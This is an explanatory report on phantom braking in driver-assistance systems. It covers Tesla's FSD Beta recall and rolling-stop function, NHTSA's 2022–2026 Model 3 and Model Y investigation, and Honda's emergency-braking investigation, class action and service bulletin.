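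The engineers could produce the fault at will, which mattered most for the repair. Tesla wrote that they "deterministically reproduced" it, meaning that the same steps gave the same result. This makes a clean test after the repair far more informative. Even if the steps had triggered the fault only half the time, an unrepaired fault would have had only about a 0.1% chance of not appearing in ten attempts. By contrast, under the rule of three, checking the repair of a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 clean miles.

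The same sequence helps explain how the fault could get past testing before release. Jalopnik's *Tesla Rolled Back Full Self-Driving Beta Because Of 'Some Issues'* quoted Musk's explanation that internal testers cannot cover every hardware configuration in all conditions, "hence public beta". But the trigger Tesla later described was a sequence of events, not a rare piece of hardware. The car parked, one chip went to sleep, and the car woke and drove near other vehicles. A test car that never slept between runs could have driven any number of miles without braking falsely. Tesla hasn't said whether its testers tried waking the cars from these modes.

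Finally, Tesla could go back to an earlier version, which let it protect drivers before anyone knew the cause. Reverting was also a test, because if the braking stopped with the old software, that would point to the new release. SlashGear's *Tesla Pulled The Latest FSD Beta From Owners' Cars Today* pointed out that the wireless link made the reversal fast. The same link had delivered the fault to thousands of cars overnight.

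Reverting an update works only if the earlier version is free of the fault. There may be no such version if the behaviour has been present since the car was new or has developed gradually over many releases. Reverting also undoes any other improvements in the update, and here it temporarily removed the feature that the testers had signed up for.

### The rolling stop, a behaviour Tesla had designed

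Version 10.3 also drew attention to rolling stops, in which a car passes a stop sign slowly without halting. FSD Beta had been performing them for a year. The new version added a menu with three driving profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive, and The Verge highlighted Tesla's warning that in the Assertive profile the car "may perform rolling stops".

Many accounts, including the senators' letter, dated the function to October 2021, when the menu appeared. Tesla dated it to 20 October 2020 in its later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The function let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the owner had enabled it, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise the car came to a complete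 stop.

Attention on social media led NHTSA to question Tesla, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2022). The two met on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles to disable the function.

The cause of the rolling stops needed no investigation, because Tesla had programmed the cars to make them. Yet 15 months passed between the release and the recall decision, compared with three days for the false braking. Owners who had enabled rolling stops had little reason to complain about them, and Tesla recorded no related warranty claims, field reports or crashes. A pedestrian who saw a rolling stop couldn't have known that the car was programmed to do it and hadn't made a mistake.

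Musk and NHTSA disagreed about whether the rolling-stop rule was acceptable. Musk wrote that there were "no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. NHTSA replied that the law also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". The reporter Tom Krisher noted that rolling stops are illegal in most states.

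Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla's machine learning could easily misidentify objects, and asked what would happen if the software decided that a child crossing the street was not "relevant". This is the strongest objection to Musk's defence, because a car at 5.6 mph can stop quickly, but only for someone it has detected. A full stop protects people even when detection fails, and gives the supervising driver a moment to notice them. The lack of crashes couldn't show whether the feature was safe, because only about 2,000 vehicles were testing the software as late as the third quarter of 2021.

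Tesla could remove the rolling stop by disabling one function. Stop signs were an issue again in February 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. NHTSA's concerns included how long the cars appeared to stay still at some stop signs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla entered "NR", for not reported, as the cause and recorded that it did not agree with the agency's analysis. In its notice about the remedy, *Over-the-Air (OTA) recall*, Tesla promised to make the slowdown before stop signs feel "more perceptible and natural".

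Later versions made such behaviour harder to trace to a decision. Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code and that version 12 replaced basically all of it with neural networks. During Musk's 2023 demonstration of version 12, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting, InsideEVs reported. Human drivers routinely do the same, and one of Musk's colleagues put the share who always stop completely at 0.5%, according to Notebookcheck. A network trained on human driving could therefore learn the rolling stop without anyone choosing to include it. Engineers would then have no single function to disable, and would have to change the training or add a rule that overrides the network.

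## Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, investigated for phantom braking from 2022 to 2026

Tesla repaired version 10.3 of FSD Beta within two days, but other Tesla owners kept reporting phantom braking for years. Many were using only adaptive cruise control or Autopilot, the company's standard driver-assistance system. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22-002, into Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case without a recall on 29 June 2026. The problem did not begin overnight with one release, as it had with version 10.3. Drivers and safety experts suspected that the cause was the removal of radar, which Tesla had stopped fitting a few months before complaints rose.

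### Tesla removes the radar

Until spring 2021, these cars combined radar with eight cameras. Tesla then announced, in a notice quoted by Electrek, that from May Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would come without radar and rely on "camera vision and neural net processing", a system it called Tesla Vision. At first, Tesla limited Autosteer, its automatic steering function, to 75 mph and required a longer minimum following distance.

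Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from cars built after 27 April because they had no radar, and that IIHS planned to withdraw its own top award. NHTSA removed the check marks on its website for forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking and two other safety features, so it knew about the sensor change long before it opened an investigation.

In May 2021 Musk said that dropping radar would address phantom braking, according to Reuters' *US safety regulator reviews Tesla driver complaints over false braking* (2022). A month earlier he had argued that cameras were much more precise than radar, and that Tesla should rely on cameras instead of reconciling the two when they disagreed. Removing radar could prevent errors like the Nissan Rogue's, because a car without radar can't misread a radar echo from a bridge.

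But a car without radar also can't use it to check what the cameras detect, such as when the software mistakes a shadow for an object. Koopman, the engineering professor who criticised the rolling stops, made this argument in The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022). He said other companies cross-check several types of sensor, and with only one type "it's harder to be sure". He also blamed developers for setting the detection threshold badly, which can happen with any set of sensors.

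### Complaints from November 2021

Phantom-braking complaints to NHTSA rose sharply in November 2021, about six months after Tesla dropped radar from the cars and days after it recalled FSD Beta 10.3. The Washington Post counted 107 complaints in three months across several model years of the Model 3 and Model Y, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. November alone accounted for 51, according to Tesla North's *Tesla ‘Phantom Braking’ Complaints to NHTSA Have Increased Lately* (2022).

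Many owners said their cars braked on two-lane roads when a truck approached in the opposite lane. One car slowed from 50 mph almost to a stop on a straight road around noon. In San Francisco, an Uber driver's Model Y braked from 25 to 15 mph for a real object, a plastic bag.

Some owners had driven both older and newer Teslas. Ben Morris told the Post that his 2017 Model X had very rarely braked for nothing, while his family saw it every day in their 2021 Model Y. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11457284* describes a Minnesota owner who had made the same 500-mile round trip several times in a 2018 Model 3 without any phantom braking, then experienced it repeatedly on a road trip in a 2022 Model 3. These comparisons are more useful than a lone complaint because the driver, and sometimes the road, is the same. They still can't show whether radar made the difference, since the newer cars also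 ran newer software.

The Post published its analysis on 2 February 2022. NHTSA received about 250 more complaints in the next two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe*. On 8 February senators cited the Post's findings in a letter to Tesla, and on 16 February NHTSA opened its investigation. The agency later said it did so because of the trend in complaints since November, and noted that complaints had coincided with the recall, the opening of the case and media coverage.

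| Date | Complaints to NHTSA | When NHTSA gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 | At closing, 2026 |
| 16 February 2022 | 354 | At opening, 2022 |
| 16 February 2022 | 314 | At closing, 2026 |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 | In its first letter to Tesla |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 | At closing, 2026 |

NHTSA hasn't explained why it gave two different complaint counts for the day it opened the case. It may have removed duplicates, or complaints that didn't fit its later definition of the problem. By either count, most of the complaints behind the investigation arrived in the first seven weeks of 2022.

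NHTSA first estimated that the case covered 416,000 cars. The final figure was 695,000, probably because Tesla was still building 2022 models when the case opened. NHTSA recorded that the braking could happen "often repeatedly in a single drive cycle", which should have made it easier to study than a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles.

WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation* reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety welcomed NHTSA's new willingness to act on Tesla but criticised its "piecemeal investigative approach". Brooks thought the agency should confront Tesla's practice of testing unfinished software on the public. The investigation was narrow. For example, it left out the 2021 Model S, although an Alabama owner of one described repeated braking for oncoming traffic.

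### Two updates and two letters

Tesla changed the software almost immediately, releasing firmware 2022.4.5.1 in February and 2022.4.5.17 in March. NHTSA wrote that the updates were meant "to target aspects of the subject system programming that affect unexpected deceleration". The agency did not say which aspects, or whether Tesla had retrained a neural network, raised a threshold or rewritten a rule.

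Neither Tesla nor NHTSA ever determined that the cars had a safety defect, so the recall duty that NHTSA had pointed out to Tesla four months earlier did not apply. Tesla could therefore change how these cars braked without publishing a reason, whereas it had to name a cause for version 10.3.

On 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla its first information request, with eleven numbered questions. NHTSA asked for Tesla's own assessment of each condition that could lead to unnecessary braking, including the cause, the failure mechanism, and the speeds and driving scenarios involved. It also asked about tests with metal bridges, curves, oncoming traffic, shadow patterns and glare on the horizon, and about every relevant hardware or software change and the reason for it. These questions cover most of the steps from sensor signal to brake command. Full answers would probably have shown whether Tesla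 blamed a learned component.

The agency also requested each car's total mileage with the driver-assistance system engaged. With that figure, it could have calculated the number of false braking events per mile.

NHTSA's next request, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), came more than two years later, on 11 July 2024. It asked for updated records on each car and each incident, and added 2023 and 2024 models as "peer vehicles" for comparison. It no longer asked for mileage with the system engaged.

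In a version of its letter dated 30 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the purpose and expected effectiveness of each software release, and for a chart of the releases over time with the number of affected cars. That version was probably a draft, because it still had a placeholder for the investigator's name and the agency's closing document lists only the letters of May 2022 and July 2024. Tesla may therefore never have had to say how well it expected each release to work.

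In its July letter, NHTSA followed up on its earlier request for Tesla's own tests and analyses by asking for the speed, duration and deceleration in 148 clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns events" in "Investigation #3". Tesla's answers to the first letter had therefore described at least one internal investigation in which someone reviewed recordings and confirmed that cars had slowed for no reason, so the evidence went beyond drivers' impressions. Without the number of clips reviewed, we can't tell what share of reported events were real false positives.

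NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for answering the questions about incidents and clips from 15 August to 11 October. Tesla needed time to compile large datasets, retrieve archived data and review telemetry by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE22002-02* (2024). If someone has to examine each incident, finding the causes of thousands of them is slow even for the company that holds the data.

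The public can't check the results. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its final response confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that the data would show competitors how its software worked, what its cars recorded and how it investigated incidents. It also warned that "nefarious actors" might use the material to smear its brand. The first argument is partly convincing, since a record of what a car detected before it braked reveals how the system works. It is a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as the number of confirmed false positives under each software version.

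### What Tesla's own files contained

A leak gave the public a partial view of Tesla's internal complaints while the investigation was open. In May 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on about 100 gigabytes of company data, known as the Tesla Files. The files included more than 1,500 braking complaints about cars built from 2015 to March 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Tesla data leak reportedly reveals thousands of safety complaints* (2023). These complaints included 139 cases of unintended emergency braking and 383 phantom stops caused by false collision warnings, according to electrive's *Data leaked appears to show Tesla Autopilot malfunctions* (2023).

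The files also described more than 1,000 crashes. These covered all models and many kinds of problems, so they don't contradict NHTSA's finding that phantom braking caused no crashes in the cars it studied.

The leak shows that customers had complained to Tesla about unwanted braking for years before complaints to NHTSA rose. The oldest complaints in the files date from 2015, when Tesla's cars still had radar, so the removal of radar can't explain all phantom braking in Teslas. It could still have made the problem more common or changed what triggered it.

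The leaked total is also far too low to show the size of the problem. NHTSA later recorded 25,731 reports held by Tesla for only two model years of two cars, about 17 times the number of braking complaints in the leaked files. Tesla's later count covered a longer period and may have included material missing from the leaked tables. How staff handled complaints could also have affected the written record, since the Los Angeles Times reported efforts at Tesla to limit written contact with customers.

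Tesla did not answer the 65 questions Handelsblatt sent it. Its lawyer tried to prevent publication and wrote that a "disgruntled former employee" had probably misused their access as a service technician. DW later identified the source of the leak as Lukasz Krupski, a former employee.

Tesla has said little publicly about phantom braking in these cars. It closed its press office in 2020 and did not respond to the Post in February 2022. Musk, meanwhile, said Autopilot was "unequivocally safer" than ordinary driving. Some owners said Tesla had told them the braking was normal, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'*. But when Tesla recalled version 10.3, it acknowledged that false braking could increase "the risk of a rear-end collision from a following vehicle", Reuters reported. Any explanation Tesla gave NHTSA for the braking in PE22-002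 is not public.

### Lawsuits and inquiries abroad

Owners also sued Tesla in August 2022. Their lawsuit, Alvarez Toledo v. Tesla, concerns the same cars as the NHTSA investigation. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2022), the plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had rushed its driver-assistance features to market before they were safe, and that the cars detected obstacles that did not exist.

In Santiago v. Tesla, a 2023 Chicago case, the plaintiffs alleged that the company had known about phantom braking since 2015 and failed to warn buyers. Judge Georgia Alexakis dismissed part of the case but let the rest proceed, Notebookcheck reported. *Tesla Forward Collision Warning Lawsuit Survives Dismissal Motion* describes a later ruling in a class action about false collision warnings. The court allowed a claim that Tesla had deceived customers by omitting information. The plaintiffs also alleged that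 false warnings raised premiums for drivers with Tesla insurance, because the company based premiums on how they drove and counted the warnings against them.

A court that lets a claim proceed has not decided that the claim is true. NHTSA considers whether a problem creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, but a buyer who says that Tesla hid a known problem does not have to prove that it does. The agency's decision to close its investigation therefore doesn't settle the lawsuits. Plaintiffs can seek internal documents if a case goes far enough, so the lawsuits could still produce more evidence.

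Outside the United States, questions about the Tesla Files leak mainly concerned personal data. According to Handelsblatt, a German state commissioner informed the Dutch data protection authority, which is not responsible for brakes, because Tesla has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Most of the leaked complaints came from the United States, but some came from other countries, according to ETSC's *Thousands of complaints about driver assistance system safety issues on Tesla vehicles* (2023). The French investigation into unexpected braking began with drivers of various brands, not with the leak.

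### The figures at closing

When NHTSA closed the case, it counted 1,182 complaints in its own records and 25,731 reports held by Tesla, a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates. It recorded no crashes, injuries or deaths.

The two sets of reports add up to 26,913, so 1,013 were duplicates. If each duplicate was a complaint an owner had sent to both Tesla and NHTSA, Tesla already knew about 86% of the complaints in NHTSA's file, while NHTSA had received less than 5% of all the reports. Tesla held almost 22 reports for every complaint to the agency. The early-warning columns in the closing document all contain zeros, so NHTSA apparently learned of Tesla's much larger collection only by asking.

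The agency also gave a count of 3,547, labelled as unique vehicle identification numbers, without saying which reports it covered. If it covered all 25,900, there would be about seven reports per car, but if it covered only some, more cars could have been affected. NHTSA had also told Tesla in 2022 to count repeated incidents in the same car, and multiple reports of the same incident, separately. The published figures therefore can't show what share of the 695,000 cars braked for no reason.

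### How dangerous was the braking?

NHTSA closed the case partly because the typical event was mild, with the car losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds before the driver overrode the braking. The agency concluded that the cars behind did not come close enough to cause a collision.

A calculation supports this for drivers who are paying attention. Suppose the driver behind copies the slowdown exactly, but *t* seconds later. That driver spends *t* extra seconds at the old speed instead of the new one, so the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by *t*. The delays below are illustrative.

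| Speed lost | Gap lost with a 1.5-second delay | Gap lost with a 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 7 metres | 13 metres |
| 20 mph | 13 metres | 27 metres |
| 30 mph | 20 metres | 40 metres |

At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of about 63 metres, which is enough in every row. A driver half a second behind has only 16 metres. If the car in front lost 20 mph, that driver would narrowly avoid it if they reacted after 1.5 seconds, but would hit it if they reacted after 3 seconds, unless the driver in front pressed the accelerator in time. Phantom braking was therefore dangerous mostly when the driver behind was close or distracted.

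Some reported events were also worse than typical. Marlin Myers of Pennsylvania told the Post that his Model Y had dropped from around 70 to 40 mph about eight times since June 2021. Another owner reported losing 11 mph in less than a second, hard enough to snap the driver's head forward. NHTSA's typical range runs from gentle braking to a loss of 20 mph in one second, which is about 0.9 g and close to an emergency stop. The agency had asked for the deceleration in each incident but published only the range, so readers can't tell how many events were near the severe end.

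The lack of crashes is better evidence of low risk. By the rule of three, if the 25,900 reports were a fair sample of phantom braking, no more than about one event in 8,600 would lead to a crash. The true rate is probably lower, because drivers are more likely to report a crash than a scare. But one in 8,600 would still mean about 80 crashes a year if each of the 695,000 cars braked falsely once a year. Tesla would very likely have heard of some of those, so several years without a known crash support the agency's view of the risk.

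NHTSA's view also depends on which events it counted. In 2022 it included false collision alerts and unnecessary emergency braking in the alleged defect, but when it closed the investigation it treated emergency braking and its collision warnings as separate. Owners' accounts don't separate them so clearly. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11479245* describes a trip between San Diego and Tucson in which a collision alert sounded during the first of several sudden slowdowns, and the braking was very abrupt. The Post found that some drivers had experienced phantom braking without using Autopilot. If NHTSA excluded such events from its final judgement, it left out some of the hardest braking, which resembled the fault that led Tesla to recall version 10.3.

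### Did the move to cameras cause it?

NHTSA wrote only that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the move to cameras alone. That describes a match in timing, but doesn't explain how the change would cause phantom braking.

Many owners' accounts mention shadows, which somewhat supports the theory because shadows can cause errors in a camera but not in a radar. To show that shadows triggered the braking, however, investigators would need to know how often cars passed through similar shadows without braking.

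The timing is less clear, because Tesla began delivering cars without radar in May 2021 but complaints to NHTSA did not start rising until November. Part of the delay could be due to the growing number of such cars and the time owners took to complain. The increase also came just after the recall of version 10.3, which drew attention to false braking.

NHTSA could have tested the theory more directly by comparing model-year 2021 cars built before and after Tesla removed the radar. If the earlier cars had far fewer incidents per mile than the later ones while running the same software version, the sensors would be the likely cause. The agency had asked Tesla for each car's build date and the software version at the time of each incident, but it published no such comparison. It also published no results for the 2023 and 2024 peer vehicles.

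Even a clear difference would not have shown which component was at fault. After Tesla removed radar, neural networks had to estimate distance and speed from camera images, and Tesla had to adapt the rest of the software to those estimates. More phantom braking could come from errors in the networks, a threshold that suited the old sensors, or the loss of radar as a cross-check, and each would need a different fix. In a separate investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA also reviewed how Tesla introduced the camera-only system. That investigation concerns hazards the cars may have missed, so it could reveal weaknesses in the cameras without explaining why cars braked when nothing was there.

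### Did the updates repair it?

The agency's other main reason for closing the case was that reports had nearly stopped. It counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) mentions the software updates of early 2022 and then immediately this decline, an order that could suggest the updates caused it.

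Complaints rose from 354 when the case opened to 758 on 4 May, by which time Tesla had released both updates. Some of the new complaints were probably about earlier events, and publicity about the investigation may have prompted others, so the increase doesn't prove that the updates failed. If the later incident figures refer to complaints to NHTSA, about 350 more arrived between May 2022 and the end of 2023. The agency gave no annual totals for 2022 or 2023, the years that would best show whether the decline followed the updates.

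The updates, and later releases that NHTSA did not mention, may have helped reduce phantom braking. But complaints can also fall while phantom braking continues. Owners may stop complaining after the news coverage fades, learn to press the accelerator, or give up on cruise control, as Myers did. People who have complained once have little reason to complain again every month.

The recent figures probably come only from owners who wrote to NHTSA, because Tesla gave its final response in October 2024 and the agency lists no later request. Tesla had always held far more reports than owners sent to NHTSA, with an overall ratio of 22 to one. At that ratio, the 45 incidents in 2024 would correspond to almost 1,000 reports at Tesla. The ratio may well have changed, but Tesla could still have many reports even if the agency received few.

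NHTSA would need the rate of confirmed false slowdowns per mile of driver-assistance use, before and after each update, to tell whether complaints fell because of a repair or because attention faded. If the rate dropped steeply in cars that had just installed an update, but not in cars still waiting for it, that would be strong evidence that the update worked. Tesla could estimate this rate from its cars' recordings without relying on complaints, and the 148 clips show that it had a way to confirm individual events.

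## Honda's emergency braking and the dispute over what counts as a defect

NHTSA treated emergency braking as a separate matter when it closed its Tesla case, but the Honda complaints are entirely about emergency braking. Honda calls its version the Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS). Owners of the Accord and the CR-V, two of Honda's best-selling models, say it brakes hard with nothing ahead, and some allege that this has caused crashes. Honda accepts that the system isn't perfect. The company, its customers and NHTSA disagree about whether unnecessary braking makes the cars defective.

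### From three owners to three million cars

CR-V owners took Honda to court long before federal investigators took up the dispute. On 14 May 2018, three owners in California sued the company, claiming that its collision-avoidance system made their cars less safe, according to Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22-003, on 21 February 2022, five days after opening the Tesla case. It had 278 complaints, 171 about the CR-V and 107 about the Accord, and six of them alleged a collision with minor injuries. The investigation covered 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs and 2018 to 2019 Accords, an estimated 1,732,000 cars.

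Complaints then came in quickly. NHTSA appears to number complaints about all makes of vehicle in order of arrival. In its 2024 list of Honda complaints, 63 fall within a run of 254 consecutive numbers, not long after the last complaint on the 2022 list. For a short time, about a quarter of all complaints to NHTSA may have been about this fault. News of the investigation is the most likely reason for the increase.

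In January 2023, a division chief in the agency's defects office told the owner of a 2020 CR-V that the office was reviewing reports about 2017 to 2022 models but that "no investigation has been opened" (Reid, 2023). The agency's investigation PE22-003 had been open for almost 11 months by then, although it didn't yet cover the 2020 model. The letter's reference number later appeared in the list of complaints supporting the next stage of the investigation.

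That stage, engineering analysis EA24-002, began on 15 April 2024. NHTSA added the 2020 to 2022 models, which brought the total to about three million vehicles. The preliminary evaluation had taken almost 26 months, against a target of eight.

### The missing total

When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it gave figures for the complaints it had received and for all sources combined, including Honda's records. The combined figures count each vehicle once.

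| | Complaints to NHTSA | All sources combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,294 | Blanked out |
| Reports alleging a crash | 31 | 47 |
| Reports alleging an injury | 50 | 93 |

The public document has a gap where the combined number of reports should be, and it omits Honda's own count. Carrier Management (2024), which carried a Reuters story from the week of the announcement, reported 2,876 "consumer complaints". That is probably the missing total, which NHTSA may have published and then withdrawn. If so, at least 1,582 of the vehicles were in Honda's records but not in NHTSA's complaints. Similarly, at least 16 of the 47 alleged crashes were missing from NHTSA's complaints and reached the agency only through other sources.

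There seems to be little reason to keep the total confidential, since a competitor could learn almost nothing about how a braking system works from a count of complaints. NHTSA published both Honda's count, 412, and the combined total, 475, in its other Honda investigation, which covers the Insight and the Passport.

The 47 alleged crashes set this case apart from Tesla's, in which NHTSA recorded none among 25,900 reports. One reason may be that emergency braking can be much harder than a slowdown under cruise control, leaving the driver behind less time to react. Reporting habits could also explain part of the difference, if Honda owners mostly complained after something serious while Tesla owners also reported mild events. NHTSA hasn't said how many of the Honda crashes it confirmed.

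### "Normal" and "could not reproduce"

Honda gave NHTSA an analysis of the braking and argued that some customers may have had "an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. Alongside this argument, NHTSA cited written accounts from many owners. Some said that dealers could not reproduce the braking, and others said that dealers had called it normal.

Honda's explanation is plausible for some complaints. According to a later owner's manual, Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)* can respond to oncoming vehicles, pedestrians and moving bicycles, as well as to vehicles ahead. A driver might miss one of these and conclude that the car had braked for nothing. Other drivers may have expected the system never to make mistakes.

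But understanding the system's limits doesn't stop the car from braking. At best, the driver learns to press the accelerator or turn the system off. The manual doesn't warn the driver behind, who is the one likely to hit the car.

Dealers who call the braking normal accept that it happens, while those who can't reproduce it have learned very little, because a fault that depends on the scene in front of the car is hard to find in a workshop.

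A mechanic can check for a broken part by reading the car's stored trouble codes, but a false detection may leave no code, since the camera, radar and brakes can all be working as designed. A test drive is also unlikely to reveal the problem. If a car brakes falsely once in 1,000 miles, often enough to alarm its owner every month, the chance that it will do so on a ten-mile test drive is about 1%.

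A mechanic is more likely to reproduce sudden braking by driving where it has happened before. In vindecoder.site's *2021 Honda Accord Complaint* (2026), an owner describes two bridges in their town where the car brakes suddenly. At one, the car behind almost hit theirs. Honda told the owner to pay a dealer hundreds of dollars for a diagnosis. A dealer could learn more from a few drives under those bridges than from a full day with the car in the workshop.

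Even those drives could mislead, because if the car brakes on only one pass in five, it will complete four passes without braking about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The owner blames the dark shadow each bridge casts on the road, but Honda's system uses radar as well as a camera, and the radar might be reacting to the bridge itself. Driving the same route under heavy cloud would help identify the cause. If the braking stopped when the shadows disappeared, the camera would be the likelier source.

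In June 2022, NHTSA (2022) asked Honda how bridges, railway crossings, steel plates, guard rails, sun glare and the slope of the road affected its emergency braking system. The agency also asked how the Accord and CR-V differed from "peer vehicles", including the Honda Civic and Pilot, on points including the angle of the windscreen and how well the radar filtered out echoes from the ground.

Two years later, NHTSA asked for much more detail about each incident. *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) covers the location, the type of road, and features such as an overpass or construction plate. It also covers data stored in the car about the nearest braking event: the speed before and after, how long and how hard the car braked, and which system gave the command. NHTSA also asked whether Honda had confirmed or duplicated the problem.

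Stored data of this kind could settle some of the arguments between owners and dealers. A record of emergency braking at 60 mph would prove that the braking happened, though not that it was unnecessary. An investigator who matched several such records to the same empty stretch of road would have good evidence of a false positive.

American Honda, the company's US arm, searched its customer-service records, field reports, legal files and a system called Tech Line, and sent NHTSA the results in files marked confidential. The public version of its reply omits the counts and the company's analysis. By July 2024, the number of complaints NHTSA itself had received had risen to 1,397.

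### Imperfect or defective?

While the investigation continued, the owners' lawsuit moved towards a trial. Their technical expert, Roland Hoover, who had worked on driver-assistance systems, argued that Honda's system "should never activate hard braking in the absence of an imminent collision". The plaintiffs claimed that buyers had overpaid for cars with a software design flaw that Honda had failed to disclose, so they did not have to show that every owner had experienced unnecessary hard braking.

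Honda objected that Hoover hadn't inspected the cars or the software, and couldn't identify the cause of the alleged defect or a remedy. It dismissed the supporting evidence as "a few Honda documents and a smattering of unverified anecdotes". It also argued that customers have no shared definition of hard braking and can't tell whether a particular stop was necessary.

That last objection has some force, since drivers do sometimes miss real hazards. The demand that owners identify a cause is less reasonable. They can report what a car did, but Honda had the design documents and software, so working out why the car did it was mostly Honda's job.

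One of Honda's own documents helped the owners. In *Kathleen A. Cadena, et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2024), the order allowing the class action, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California quoted a Honda specification in which "any false positives are considered unacceptable". That is hard to reconcile with dealers telling customers that the braking was normal. But engineers often write targets that they know no product will fully meet, so the specification doesn't prove that Honda thought its cars were defective.

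Judge Michael Fitzgerald let the case proceed for owners in eight states, reasoning that the alleged defect was in software and so would affect every car with the system. Fitzgerald also barred Hoover's opinions on safety because the expert's report included no findings on it. The definition of "hard braking" is blacked out in the public copy of the order.

By the time of the trial in March 2026, the case covered more than 100,000 drivers of 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs and 2018 to 2020 Accords. Law360 reported that Honda's lawyer told the jury the system was not "perfect" but was not defective by industry standards. The company also pointed to the warnings in its manuals. According to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*, some owners had stopped driving their cars, and Honda said they could have turned the system off with a button.

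On 31 March the jury rejected the contract claims of the California and New York owners. It could not agree on a claim under a California consumer protection law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). Several outlets, including CarBuzz in *Honda's Phantom Braking Legal Battle Is Finally Over After Nearly A Decade*, nevertheless described the result as a complete victory for Honda.

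Honda's central argument is correct but incomplete. Because reducing false braking increases the risk of missing real hazards, no manufacturer could sell emergency braking if a single false positive made a car defective. But the same argument would excuse a car that braked for no reason every day. To distinguish an acceptable system from a defective one, someone has to set a limit on false braking.

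Neither side's position provides that number. Hoover's "never" would make it zero, and "not perfect" sets no limit. After the verdict, Honda said the allegations did not reflect the "common real-world performance" of its system, but an uncommon fault can still be unacceptable.

In 2024, NHTSA asked Honda for any false-positive rate the system was required to meet and for a receiver operating characteristic curve, a graph of how many real hazards a system catches at each rate of false alarms. With that curve, the agency could judge whether Honda had chosen a poor threshold or had built a detector that performed badly at every threshold. If Honda had set a lower threshold than other carmakers, it could defend that choice by pointing to the crashes that setting prevented, but a poor detector would be harder to defend.

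The verdict doesn't bind NHTSA or settle the dispute in court. In November 2025 the same judge let some claims in a second proposed class action continue, according to Law360's *Andrea Sivakova v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc*. Fitzgerald found that drivers who leased their cars hadn't had full access to the manual, which weakens the argument that Honda had warned them.

### One update, two descriptions

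Gibbs Mura, the plaintiffs' law firm, says in *Honda Accord and CR-V Automatic Braking Lawsuit* that some owners reported the braking to Honda and were told no fix existed. On 24 July 2026, less than four months after the verdict, Honda released a software fix that dealers could install in about 18 minutes without new parts.

Honda described the update to dealers in Service Bulletin 26-091, and rewrote the description a week later.

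| | Version 1, 24 July 2026 | Version 2, 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the update | "software programming issues" | To "enhance driver experience" |
| Effect on the car | "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" | Changes when the car slows down, or by how much |
| Systems named | Emergency braking | Emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and road departure mitigation |
| Software for the hybrid Accord | 36802-TWA-A220 | 36802-TWA-A220 |
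| Software for the petrol Accord | 36802-TVA-A190 | 36802-TVA-A190 |
| Software for the CR-V | 36802-TLA-A080 | 36802-TLA-A080 |

In the first version of the explanation, *Product Update* (2026), American Honda said it had identified a "condition" that could make cars slow down unexpectedly. In the second, it mentioned no problem. The program numbers are identical, so the software apparently stayed the same.

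Honda listed the parts of the bulletin it had revised but gave no reason. It may have wanted a more accurate description, since the software covers three systems and the first version named only one. That would explain the new title and the longer list of systems, but Honda could have made those changes without deleting the words "issues" and "unexpected". Legal caution is a likely motive for the deletions. Honda was facing a federal investigation, an undecided consumer claim and a second lawsuit, and a plaintiff could quote the first version as an admission.

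The original wording may not have admitted much, however. Erik Blank, who manages Honda's recalls, also used the phrase "software programming issue" in *Product Update* (2026), the dealer message announcing the update. Ten months earlier, in an unrelated message also titled *Product Update*, Blank (2025) had used it to explain a fault in the crash-data recorder of the 2026 CR-V. Honda seems to use the phrase for anything it can fix with new software. The phrase doesn't identify a sensor, a threshold or a learned component.

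According to the second version, the new software also changes cruise control and road departure mitigation. If so, some of the braking that owners blamed on the emergency system may have come from one of those systems, a possibility NHTSA had also asked about. Neither version makes clear whether the cars now recognise hazards better or just brake less readily.

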